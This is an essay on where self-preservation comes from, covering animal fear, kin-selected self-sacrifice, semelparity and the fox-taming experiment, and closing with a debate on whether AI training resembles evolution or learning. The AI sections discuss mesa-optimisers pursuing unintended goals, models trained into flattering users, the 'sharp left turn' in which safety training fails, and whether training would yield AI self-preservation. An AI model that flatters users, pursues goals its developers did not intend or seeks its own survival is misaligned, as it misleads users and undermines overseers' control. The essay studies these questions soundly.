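Sources disagree about whether monkeys need to learn to fear snakes. In 1980, Mineka and colleagues compared 10 rhesus monkeys from the wild with 10 from the laboratory. Most of the wild monkeys showed considerable fear of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory monkeys reacted only mildly, according to the researchers' summary reproduced in *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in PsychTable's catalogue of proposed evolved traits. Öhman and Mineka cite a review that found fear of large snakes in 11 groups of wild primates but no consistent fear in captive ones.

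Shiba, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, regard fear of snakes as innate. They put a box containing a rubber cobra in the home cages of 49 marmosets (small South American monkeys) that had never seen a snake. The marmosets stayed further away and moved less than when the box was empty. *Prefrontal influences on the function of the neural circuitry underlying anxious temperament* similarly describes rhesus monkeys as "naturally fearful of snakes". The monkeys in that study took the most time to reach for food near a real snake, less time near a fake one and the least near a neutral object.

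Differences between the experiments may explain much of this disagreement. Marmosets and rhesus monkeys are only distantly related. The distance an animal keeps can also reveal milder fear than a refusal to eat, since an animal refuses food only if its fear outweighs its appetite. Another weakness is that the marmoset experiment compared a rubber snake with an empty box. Many animals avoid any unfamiliar object, so a different one might have had some of the same effect. The evidence is consistent with an inherited wariness that is mild in some species and that experience can turn into intense fear. It does not support the claim that every monkey is born with the intense fear seen in wild monkeys.

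### Learning what not to fear

Watching others can also prevent fear. In 1986, Mineka and Cook let some monkeys watch a calm monkey with snakes before they saw a frightened one. Coelho, Polák and colleagues (2021) report in *Fear inoculation among snake experts* that these monkeys did not acquire the fear, whereas monkeys that had only spent time near snakes beforehand did. The other monkey's calm, rather than familiarity with snakes, apparently protected the first group. Albert, Benke and Melzig (2026), in *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, describe the result slightly more cautiously, as less fear or none.

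Albert and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 74 people, using a device that briefly made it hard to breathe. Some participants first watched a calm person go through this, some watched a frightened person, and some saw an empty chair. All three groups then learned to fear a coloured shape that came before their own breathing difficulty, so watching the calm person did not prevent this learning. Only those who had watched the frightened person startled more at a sudden noise while the shape was on the screen, a result the researchers call preliminary. Breathlessness is unpleasant in itself, which may be why watching a calm person did not prevent the fear here, although it can prevent a fear of snakes learned from watching others.

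Coelho, Polák and colleagues also surveyed people in Bangkok. On a 12-point scale of snake fear, 14 professional snake handlers averaged 0.4, 28 firefighters who remove snakes from houses averaged 3.2, and 71 students averaged 4.4. People who had been bitten by a snake scored lower than those who had not (0.6 against 4.2). The people most likely to be bitten were those who worked with snakes every day, and anyone with a strong fear of snakes would probably have chosen another job, so this difference doesn't show that bites reduce fear.

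Young wild monkeys often give alarm calls at too many things and later stop calling at some of them. Young white-faced capuchins, for example, give alarm calls at many harmless animals, and only later learn to tell one kind of snake from another. Dorfman and colleagues describe innate fears as fast but imprecise "shortcuts" that experience makes more specific.

### Infants at the edge of a drop

Li and colleagues list heights among the dangers that animals fear innately, as do Dorfman and colleagues. This is plausible for some species. In experiments that Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk published in 1960, day-old chicks and newborn goats refused to step onto glass above a visible drop.

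The developmental psychologist Karen Adolph found that human infants need more practice to avoid falls. In a 2013 study with Kari Kretch, she placed infants at the edge of a real, adjustable drop while an experimenter stood ready to catch them. Twelve-month-olds who were experienced crawlers refused to crawl over risky drops, but infants of the same age who had just begun to walk repeatedly stepped over the edge. By 18 months, experienced walkers refused to walk over risky drops and often found another way down, such as sliding backwards.

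If the crawlers had acquired a general fear of heights, new walkers would probably have it too, since they had recently been crawlers. Adolph found similar evidence in an earlier experiment that tested the same infants in two postures. Babies who were used to sitting but new to crawling judged well how far they could lean over a gap while sitting, but fell into equally wide gaps when they tried to crawl across. Adolph argues that infants learn what their bodies can do in each posture, a form of self-protection that doesn't require fear.

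Her results do not exclude every inherited influence. An infant might be born with a mild unease near a drop that is too weak to stop an eager new walker. Infants also probably do not learn mainly from serious falls, because few have any. Their many small tumbles may teach them about balance without teaching them that a drop can kill.

### Reward as a return to balance

Pain, snakes and drops are dangers outside the body, or signs of damage from them. An animal can also die of thirst or cold without meeting any threat of this kind. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a reward function for such cases. The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to set points, a process called homeostasis. They define "drive" as a measure of how far these quantities have strayed:

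*D* = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

Each *h* is a current level and each *s* is its set point, while *n* and *m* determine how sharply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it, so an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its set points and punishing if it pushes the body away from them.

Suppose *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, and that a mouthful of food raises the animal's energy by one unit. Its reward depends on the state of the animal that eats it:

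| State before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy 3 below its set point | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Energy 1 below | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Energy at its set point | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Energy 3 below and water 3 below | 12.7 | 9.8 | 2.9 |

Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a nearly full one, and overeating is punishing. Thirst makes the same food less rewarding, which would help steer an animal towards water.

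Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations from the set points, provided that it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without this discounting, the total reward would depend only on the animal's drive at the start and end. For example, an animal's drive might start and end at 4, but fall to 0 in between on one route and rise to 9 on another. The undiscounted rewards add up to 0 on both routes, even though an animal with a drive of 9 might be close to death. If the second step is given 90% as much weight as the first, the rewards total 4 − 3.6 = 0.4 on the safe route and −5 + 4.5 = −0.5 on the dangerous one.

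The theory also explains how animals can act before anything has gone wrong. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop shrank. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had begun to warm up before any alcohol arrived. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, since it kept their temperature closer to its set point.

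Nothing in this reward function represents death. An animal that learns from it will tend to stay alive because the set points it inherited suit survival, and it will fail to protect itself where they don't. An animal also has to estimate from taste and smell how food will affect its body, long before the food is digested. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that very tasty food can mislead this estimate and cause overeating.

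### Where does the fear of death as an idea come from?

People also fear death itself, even a painless death decades away. Alex Turner, who works on giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, argues that genes cannot have specified this fear directly.

Suppose developers want a neural network to value trees. The network will form some concept of a tree during training, but the developers don't know beforehand which units will encode it, so they cannot attach a reward to those units in advance. Turner thinks the same problem applies to genes and the concept of death. A child forms the concept through experience, in neurons whose exact location the genes do not fix in advance. The genes therefore cannot build a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and responds with fear.

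Genes can build circuits that respond to sensory signals, because the nerves from the eyes, nose and skin enter the brain in predictable places. On this view, a rodent can inherit a fear of fox odour, but a person can't inherit a fear of the concept of mortality.

Turner answers the objection that concepts might settle in roughly the same place in everybody's brain by pointing to people blind from birth, who develop a very different arrangement of brain functions. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people keep the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, who nevertheless care about others. He doesn't regard the argument as a proof, and he put the chance that genes have direct access to several mental events of this kind at about 8% at one point and later at 3%.

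The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that Turner misunderstands how evolution works. Genes build slightly different brains, and the versions that work better leave more descendants. Genes don't have to search a finished brain for anything, just as they didn't have to inspect a finished spine or retina to build one. Miller also points out that thousands of vertebrate species have complex defences against accidents, starvation, parasites and predators, including surges of adrenaline and the stress hormone cortisol. By "fear of death" he means these bodily and sensory systems, which can protect an animal that has no concept of death.

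Miller is right that evolution needs no search, but this does not fully answer Turner. A spine grows in much the same place in everyone, so a mutation that improves it has a consistent effect. But if a concept forms in different neurons in different people, a mutation that connects one group of neurons to fear would help some people and do nothing useful in others. Turner can also accept Miller's examples, since they are mostly responses to signals from the senses and the body. The two agree about much of the animal evidence and are partly using the same phrase for different things.

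Others in the debate think that people learn the concept of death from their culture and that older drives make it frightening. Most children do not understand that death is permanent and happens to everyone until they are about five to seven years old. In one version of this view, people have a general drive to keep their options open. Because a dead person has no options, death would seem terrible as soon as somebody understood it, even without a gene for that particular fear. This is close to instrumental self-preservation, except that the person need not have worked out which goals death would interrupt.

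The older drives could also be bodily ones. Long before animals had large brains, they had systems that regulated hunger and temperature and responded to injury. Evolution could have connected later learning to these systems, much as Keramati and Gutkin's theory does, without having to locate each new concept in the brain. A child who hears that death is like being hurt, or like never seeing a parent again, would then link the idea of death to things that already felt bad.

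Little direct evidence distinguishes these versions, but they make different predictions. If a drive to keep options open is enough to cause fear of death, a painless death should frighten children as soon as they understand that it is permanent. If the fear comes from pain and separation, it should depend much more on how adults describe death and on what the child has already lost.

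## When do living things not preserve themselves?

Surviving usually helps an animal spread its genes, so most animals defend themselves. But a honeybee that stings a mammal dies of the injury, a sockeye salmon dies a week or two after spawning, and lizards on remote islands let people walk up to them.

### Hamilton's rule

Relatives share many of their genes, so a gene can spread by making an animal help its relatives, even if the animal has fewer offspring as a result. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when this should happen. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* gives his rule as *rb* − *c* > 0, which is the same as:

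*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the reproduction that the helper gives up, *b* is the extra reproduction that its relatives gain, and *r* is how closely they are related. *r* is normally 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

Suppose a young animal and its full siblings would each raise four offspring if they survived. If the animal dies saving two siblings, *rb* is 0.5 × 8, or 4, which only equals the cost. It has to save at least three for the gene behind the sacrifice to spread. An old animal that could expect just one more offspring only has to save one sibling, because 0.5 × 4 is 2 and the cost is 1.

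A sterile worker has almost no reproduction of its own to lose by dying, so *c* in Hamilton's rule is close to zero. The colony still loses the work the worker would have done for its relatives. Selection therefore favours a fatal act if it adds more to the colony's reproduction than the worker would have added by living.

Biologists disagree about how well the evidence supports the exact inequality in Hamilton's rule. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, the rule correctly predicted when altruism would evolve in simulated robots, even though their genes interacted in ways that the rule's usual assumptions exclude. Among wild birds, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) found in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* that birds that helped to raise others' young were less likely to survive, so helping had a cost. But *Can Hamilton's rule be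 violated?* argues that field studies usually do not test the rule properly, because they estimate *r*, *b* and *c* for a behaviour that already exists. Whether the rule holds can also depend on how researchers define costs and benefits. The dispute matters less for sterile workers, whose own reproduction is so small that the inequality does not need to be exact.

### Workers that die for the colony

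A honeybee worker's sting has barbs that lock into a mammal's elastic skin. When the bee pulls away, a weak connection in her abdomen tears, and the sting stays behind with its venom sac. *A review on self-destructive defense behaviors in social insects* (Shorter and Rueppell, 2012) reports that the detached sting can keep delivering venom for up to a minute, while an alarm chemical attracts more workers. Half of the bees that sting die within 18 hours, though some live for more than 114 hours. Before they die, they can still bite and chase the attacker.

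Some bees can sting and survive. Bumblebees lack the features that make honeybees lose their stings, according to *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period*. *Queens stay, workers leave* points out that a honeybee queen has smaller barbs than a worker and could in principle sting repeatedly. Her death would harm the colony far more than a worker's, because she lays its eggs. A female honeybee larva can become a queen or a worker depending on what it eats, so the same genes can build a body that survives stinging or one that doesn't.

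*Pre-emptive defensive self-sacrifice by ant workers* (2008), by Adam Tofilski and his colleagues, describes ants that sacrifice themselves before any attack, whereas bees sting once an attack is under way. The Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* closes its nest at sunset, and between one and eight workers finish closing it from outside. They spend up to 50 minutes kicking sand over the entrance and do not try to dig their way back in. *Sacrificial Ants*, by Choi, describes experiments in which only six of 23 ants that stayed outside were alive the next morning. A colony has more than 100,000 workers, so if it lost eight every night, it would lose less than 3% of that number in a year.

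Nobody knows exactly why the ants die. The researchers suspect that some are already old or sick, in which case the colony loses even less. The pattern is clearer in a social aphid, *Quadrartus yoshinomiyai*, whose colonies live inside swellings on plants called galls. Females that have finished reproducing gather at the edge of the gall and stick themselves to predators with a wax they cannot remove. Like the old animal in the example above, they give up little future reproduction by dying.

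### Breeding once and dying

Semelparity means breeding only once in a lifetime. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* (Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez, 2026) found reports of it in around 5,000 of the million or so named animal species.

Selection could favour parents that use all their energy on breeding once and then die. Suppose that a parent that saves some energy leaves two young that survive to breed the next year, while a parent that uses all its energy on breeding leaves an average of 2.5 and dies. If the first parent has a probability *P* of surviving to breed again, its lineage multiplies by 2 + *P* each year, compared with 2.5 for the other. Saving energy is better only if *P* is above 0.5, so a parent that would almost certainly die before the next season anyway does better by using everything now.

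Pacific salmon fit this explanation. They migrate from the sea to the upper reaches of rivers to spawn, and would have to repeat the journey to spawn again. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez report that species in the salmon family that breed only once use more than 70% of their energy reserves in reproducing, while relatives that can breed again use less than 60%. The hormones that release this energy also weaken the immune system, and organs such as the liver and kidneys deteriorate. *Reproductive Suicide* (Gems, Kern and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which castrating sockeye salmon before they spawned raised their maximum lifespan from 4.8 to 8.5 years.

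In antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, all the males die after breeding, but some females survive. The males mate at about 11 months old, often for 12 to 14 hours at a time, and die within two or three weeks. Even males that mate very little die. But males that researchers caught before the mating season and kept in a laboratory survived three years or more.

Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez think that competition between males explains why the males die. Females mate with several partners, and long matings help a male keep rivals away. A male that saved his strength for a second season might father no young in the first. An unusually dangerous habitat does not explain the deaths, because females share the males' nests and can live for two years.

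In 1977, Jerome Wodinsky tested what causes the similar decline of female octopuses. He removed the optic glands, which control sexual maturation, from Caribbean two-spot octopuses that were guarding their eggs and had stopped eating. *Multiple optic gland signaling pathways implicated* reports that the females then left their eggs, began eating again and gained weight, and that some mated again. According to Gems and colleagues, the longest survival after egg-laying began was 277 days without the glands and 51 days with them.

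Starvation alone doesn't explain why octopus mothers die. In the laboratory, California two-spot octopuses guarding eggs ate for about eight days and then refused food. After about 11 days of fasting, they declined rapidly. Some slammed into the corners of their tanks, and a few ate the tips of their own arms. Females of another octopus species can fast for more than 38 days and stay alert.

Octopuses can solve problems, and *Exploring the Effect of Age on the Reproductive and Stress Physiology* notes that people tend to regard cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, as intelligent. Yet a fasting mother octopus leaves live crabs uneaten in her tank, though before mating she would have stalked them and pounced. Her intelligence still gives her ways to get food, but she doesn't use them because changes in her glands have taken away her motivation to eat.

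In salmon and antechinuses, death looks like a side effect of hormones that help the animals breed, rather than something selection favoured directly. A male redback spider, by contrast, fathers more young if the female eats him. He flips himself into her mouth during mating, and if she eats him, he transfers sperm for longer and she becomes less likely to mate with another male.

### Tameness on islands

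Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people come close. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, checked whether this was generally true of lizards, using published measurements from 66 species. Researchers had walked steadily towards a lizard and recorded how close they got before it ran. Island species let people come closer than mainland species did, and tended to let them come closer the further the island was from the mainland. The pattern remained after the analysis allowed for the lizard's size and the researcher's walking speed.

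Lizards on remote islands are usually thought to be tame because predatory mammals rarely reach them. Running away interrupts feeding, courting or basking, so when nothing is hunting it, a nervous lizard misses opportunities that a calm one can use. The study supports this explanation only indirectly, because it measured distance to the mainland instead of counting predators. It also doesn't separate inherited tameness from tameness learned by growing up in a safe place.

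Tameness can be disastrous if predators arrive later. *What Need for Speed?* reports that feral cats alone have contributed to at least 48 documented extinctions of island species.

### Why some defences outlast the danger

Biologists call it relaxed selection when a danger no longer kills enough animals to maintain a defence against it. Even then, according to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, California ground squirrels can keep the ability to recognise rattlesnakes for more than 70,000 years after becoming isolated from them.

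This suggests that recognising snakes barely reduces a squirrel's reproduction. A useless defence that reduced reproduction by just 0.1% would fall from 99% of the population to 1% in about 9,200 generations, by the same arithmetic as for cautious and bold animals. That is less than 28,000 years, even at three years per generation. The calculation assumes that some squirrels inherit a weaker ability to recognise snakes.

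The squirrels' more demanding defences vary with the danger. *Physiological Stress Integrates Resistance to Rattlesnake Venom* reports that squirrels have the most effective behavioural defences and venom resistance where rattlesnakes are common. Where rattlesnakes are scarce, squirrels spend more time confronting snakes and are less hesitant to approach them. An animal can therefore keep its ability to recognise a danger while losing some of its caution or physical protection.

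Whether animals keep their defences also depends on whether other predators remain. Some kangaroos and wallabies apparently lost their defensive behaviour rapidly when all their predators disappeared, but losing only one or two predators had little effect. This makes sense if the same defence works against several predators. An animal that listens for foxes may also hear dogs, so it still benefits from listening after the foxes have gone.

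A behaviour that uses little energy can persist after the body part that made it useful stops working. Rattlesnakes on Santa Catalina, an island off Baja California, have only a vestigial rattle and can't make the usual warning sound, but they still shake their tails when disturbed. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* suggests that selection against the movement may be weak because snakes do it too rarely to use much energy.

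These factors do not predict every case. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* predicted that an island population of rattlesnakes would rattle less than others, partly because of what local people had said, but found no reduction. The disadvantages of a defence are also hard to measure in the wild, so it is easy to explain a surviving defence afterwards by saying that its disadvantages must have been small. A better test would measure the disadvantages of several defences first and then see which defences disappeared.

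### Breeding fear out of foxes

People can change which animals leave descendants by choosing which ones breed. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began doing this with silver foxes on a Russian fur farm. Most of the foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both, but a few were less aggressive and explored it. *Human Social Evolution* reports that he and his colleagues bred from about the tamest 10% in each generation. Several generations later, the foxes actively engaged with people instead of attacking or avoiding them. The tame foxes also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, according to *Being a Dog*.

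About nine foxes in ten contributed nothing to the next generation of the tame line, and selection this strong is rare in nature. The foxes' ancestors also included animals from Canadian farms, and breeders had already kept the stock in captivity for about 50 years, so wild foxes might take longer to become tame. *Fear and Foxes* also warns that the evidence for a standard set of bodily changes in domesticated animals is problematic. That criticism does not affect the change in behaviour, which Belyaev selected for.

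The foxes lost much of their fear of people but may have kept other defences, such as running from a wolf. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of humans, the birds became calmer but were as motivated as before to perch and to bathe in dust. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* concludes that domestication usually changes how easily something triggers a behaviour, rather than removing the behaviour.

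On Belyaev's farm, foxes that feared people left fewer offspring, as would a lizard that fled readily on an island without predators. Selection can weaken self-preservation even in a healthy animal that can learn, and an octopus can starve beside food it is clever enough to catch. Being alive or intelligent is therefore not enough to make something preserve itself, because self-preservation depends on what selection has favoured.

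## Is training an AI more like evolution or like learning within one life?

Training a language model resembles natural selection in some ways and an animal's learning in others, and researchers disagree about which comparison better predicts the goals a trained model will have. The table compares natural selection and animal learning with the three processes that shape a model.

| Process | What changes | What drives the change | How often | Information per update | What carries over | Does failure destroy what failed? |
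|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genomes in a population | Differences in survival and reproduction | Every generation | A handful of bits | Genes | Often: the animal dies or leaves no young |
| Animal learning | Synapses, the connections between neurons | Pain, reward and surprise | Continually | Hard to measure | Habits and memories, until death; others may copy some | Only if the mistake is fatal |
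| Pretraining | Weights | Errors in predicting text | Every batch of text | Many bits | All the weights | No: the same network continues with new weights |
| RL fine-tuning | Weights | Reward | Every batch of attempts | At most one bit per pass-or-fail attempt | All the weights | No: the attempt ends but the network continues |
| Model selection | Which models and designs people keep | Test results, sales and people's preferences | From several times per training run to once per release | At most three bits for a choice among eight | Weights, designs and training data | Sometimes: developers may delete a rejected model or store it |

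### How much each process can teach at once

The amounts of information below are rough. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, from the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that natural selection added only a handful of bits per generation to the human lineage. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Everything it added had to fit in a genome of 3 billion DNA letters. Each letter has four possible values, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model they discuss, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is about a thousand times as much as the genome.

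In pretraining, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the model's predictions on a batch of text, then adjusts all the weights a little in the directions that would have helped. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Mutations are random, and an animal's number of offspring depends on all its genes at once and on luck, so a useful mutation can disappear if its first carrier is unlucky.

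RL also uses gradient descent, but *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that it gets much less useful information than pretraining does. If a model attempts a task *k* times and each attempt either passes or fails, the rewards contain *k* × *H* bits, where *H* measures how uncertain each result is. Sixteen attempts provide 16 bits when the model passes half the time (*H* = 1), but fewer than five when it passes 5% of the time (*H* ≈ 0.29). In this respect, RL is closer to natural selection than pretraining is.

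Choosing the best of eight checkpoints provides at most three bits of information, equivalent to the answers to three yes-or-no questions, but the choice can affect every later model. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats training data, designs and fine-tuning objectives as the "genetic information" that populations of models share.

The last column of the table matters most for self-preservation. A language model still exists after making a disastrous mistake in training, unlike an animal that dies of one, so the training algorithm can make that mistake less likely. Developers can therefore train a model to avoid a particular failure without giving it anything like fear.

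### Why training might be more like learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, starts *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. A learning algorithm repeatedly edits the program until it plays well, much as natural selection edited the brain, through the genome, until it worked well. People who notice this resemblance may expect gradient descent to produce a human-level mind the way evolution did, without any engineer designing or understanding it.

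Byrnes instead prefers to compare the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers' work of writing the code, so it has no counterpart within the training run.

Byrnes argued that automated search suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so testing millions of them is impractical. They also rely on a few simple principles that people can work out for themselves. Byrnes therefore expected engineers to design the learning algorithm and write its reward function themselves.

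He also noted that language models differ from human learners, who keep learning while they think about a hard problem and could not solve it otherwise. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, answered questions with its weights fixed.

In 2022 Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, applied a similar argument to values. Evolution shaped people's learning processes and reward systems, and their values then developed from what they experienced. If you knew a person's reward system, way of learning and surroundings, you would learn nothing more about their values from knowing what evolution had selected for. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the network that does the thinking, as learning changes a brain.

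Pope also argued that human learning provides better evidence. Researchers can study billions of people alive today, each with a somewhat different brain and upbringing. Humans evolved only once, under conditions that scientists have to reconstruct.

Pope thinks evolution never had a chance to make people value genetic fitness, meaning success in spreading one's genes. No early human had the concept, so none could value it more than others did, and natural selection had no variation to act on. Pope is responding to the common claim that evolution failed to make people spread their genes, since many choose to have few children or none. The argument resembles Turner's that genes can't specify a fear of death as an idea.

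Pope suggested giving about 60% of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4% to evidence from evolution and 36% to other evidence, including economics, politics and experiments on AI. He said he had not considered these numbers very deeply. In a later note, he wrote that he had learned more about deep learning and moved quite a lot of weight to current machine-learning results. The original figures are therefore best read as showing how much more he trusted the analogy with human learning than the analogy with evolution.

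Pope thinks learners can come to care about things other than reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone in their family. Their relatives may have become important to them partly through rewarding experiences, but they now care about the relatives themselves. Someone who grew up enjoying the company of dogs will probably not want a future without dogs, however powerful they become. Pope finds this more reassuring than the evolution analogy because people's values have an understandable connection with what they once found rewarding.

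### Why evolution might still be a useful comparison

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is good for from what it is trying to achieve. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but it does not search for ways to do so. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on a goal represented inside it.

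Gradient descent is an optimiser, and it might produce a network that is also an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Developers choose the objective for gradient descent, but they don't directly write the network's own goal, which only has to lead to good scores during training.

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will get the same rewards. If the developers then put both agents in a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the one that seeks red things will still navigate skilfully, but it will go to a red object instead of the door.

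Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution to illustrate the same gap. Plants carry out responses that selection has favoured, while people also make plans, which can include not having children. In a footnote, the paper calls this "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a gap can exist. It also notes a difference that Pope later emphasised. Early humans could not have learned that DNA existed from anything they saw or heard, so a brain that pursued genetic fitness would have needed an innate model of it. A language model can read about its developers' aims, but it may understand them without adopting them.

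The 2026 review *Deep Learning for Physicists* still uses the example of humanity's pursuit of pleasure, love and curiosity to explain the problem. It adds that a model could develop its own objective through next-word prediction as well as through reinforcement learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy more heavily. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same website, they give the example of squirrels, which hide nuts without needing to understand winter. Evolution could more easily produce an urge to hide nuts than a brain that could work out why hiding them was useful. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar instead of a desire for good nutrition, and that taste now conflicts with eating well. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent also settles on whatever produces good scores most easily, so an advanced AI would probably end up with strange goals that nobody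 intended.

Their example from AI is flattery. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and some models now seem to have something like an urge to flatter, even when this reinforces a user's delusions. This is useful evidence about training, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with squirrels. But it doesn't clearly show a model developing a goal other than the one its training rewarded. If people gave higher scores to flattering answers, the fault was in the scoring, and the model learned what it was rewarded for.

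Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but they think some of the differences make matters worse. In their account, our ancestors benefited from seeming to be good friends. A small genome could not hold complete instructions for pretending, so evolution more easily produced people who really cared about their friends. A network with billions of weights has room for many separate rules about when to seem friendly. If that is right, the same should apply to self-preservation. A small genome favours a few broad aversions, such as pain, while a large network could respond to one kind of threat and ignore another.

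Critics think the analogy is being used in place of evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about the book's comparisons with ice cream and peacocks' tails. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) compares the argument to estimating casualties in an ongoing war from the average for past wars, when direct reports are available. It accepts only a modest conclusion from evolution, that a process can select for one thing and produce something that pursues another. That conclusion seems secure, but developers can't use it to predict how often this will happen in AI training or which goals will result.

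### Published replies to Pope

Pope returned to the subject in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas and its safety training stops working. People who expect one often point to how quickly humans overtook other animals.

Pope explains the human case by arguing that, before culture, almost everything animals learned was lost when they died. A brain that makes two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Culture allowed people to pass some of this knowledge on. Pope calculated that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Developers don't delete a network's learning after every training step, so an AI could not make a similar gain by keeping learning that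 would otherwise be lost.

He also rejected the usual account of how human goals went wrong, in which evolution trained people on the ancestral savannah and they then misbehaved in a world with contraceptives and ice cream. Nobody alive today grew up there. A modern child learns to like ice cream by eating it, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs than one model in two settings.

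Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He argued that it would have been reassuring about AI if people had turned out to care mainly about their genetic fitness, so the fact that they don't must be at least slightly worrying. The idea of separate training runs did not reassure him either, because if goals depend heavily on the details of training, developers who keep changing those details should expect the goals to change too.

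Pope replied that an observation is evidence for a general cause only if it would have been less likely without that cause. He thinks features peculiar to evolution were enough to produce the human outcome. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that optimisation generally produces goals other than its target, and that if it does, human goals were certain to diverge from genetic fitness. If human goals were also certain to diverge without this general tendency, seeing that they did leaves the estimate at 50%. If the chance of divergence without it was 90%, the estimate rises to about 53%, and if the chance was 50%, to about 67%. So Mowshowitz is right that evolution provides some evidence unless Pope's explanation is certain, but that evidence is very weak if Pope is mostly right about the cause.

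Another reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls part of Pope's essay misleading about evolutionary history and quotes his statement that animals' learning is lost when a generation dies. The rhesus monkeys that learned from their parents to fear snakes are a counterexample, because the fear could outlive the parents. This complicates Pope's explanation of the human case but does little to weaken his comparison between gradient descent and learning in a brain.

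*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) makes a different argument against the evolution analogy. It counts human intelligence as an enormous evolutionary success because there are far more humans than other great apes. One reader objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the species. For example, a gene that slightly increases its carriers' reproduction but reduces everyone's reproduction as it spreads can take over the population, even if the species then dies out. The objection is a good one because the number of humans alive doesn't show whether any of them pursue what selection favours.

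### Who chooses the reward?

Neither analogy fits the developers' role very well. Evolution had no plan, and nobody can choose what a child's brain will find painful. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training to breeding dogs. Breeders choose which behaviour to favour, as Belyaev did with his foxes, and AI developers similarly choose the training text, tasks and rewards. According to the essay, learning in the brain is still a better match for how gradient descent works, because breeders have to wait for useful variants to appear.

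Developers have less control than this suggests. They can choose which behaviour to reward, but the agent that seeks red things shows why they can't be sure what a model will learn from the reward. The same essay acknowledges that fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's character in strange and unexpected ways, which human learning rarely does.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares training to evolution and likens what a model picks up from its prompt to learning. He notes that, under certain assumptions, the average change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, so gradient descent makes the same kind of change much more efficiently. On this view, a conversation is more like a lifetime, and the weights supply the model's innate tendencies. But the weights also contain much specific knowledge, such as the plots of novels, that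 no animal could inherit in its genes.

### What this means for self-preservation

Most of this debate concerns whether an AI will share its developers' goals rather than whether it will try to survive. *The Selfish Machine* comes closer to the question of survival, suggesting that intelligent aliens might well be selfish and hungry for power, since natural selection would probably have produced them too. Optimists reply that AI has a different origin.

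Evolution produced both human goals that differ from genetic fitness and the human desire to live, but for different reasons. Selection acted directly on survival, because each of a person's ancestors had to live long enough to reproduce. In pretraining, a model gets no better score for remaining switched on afterwards. So even if AI training can produce unintended goals, as evolution did, that alone is no particular reason to expect survival to be one of them.

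Comparing training to learning within one life doesn't answer the question either, because that learning depends on signals such as pain and hunger, which evolved through natural selection. Without these signals, animals would have no basis for learning to protect themselves.

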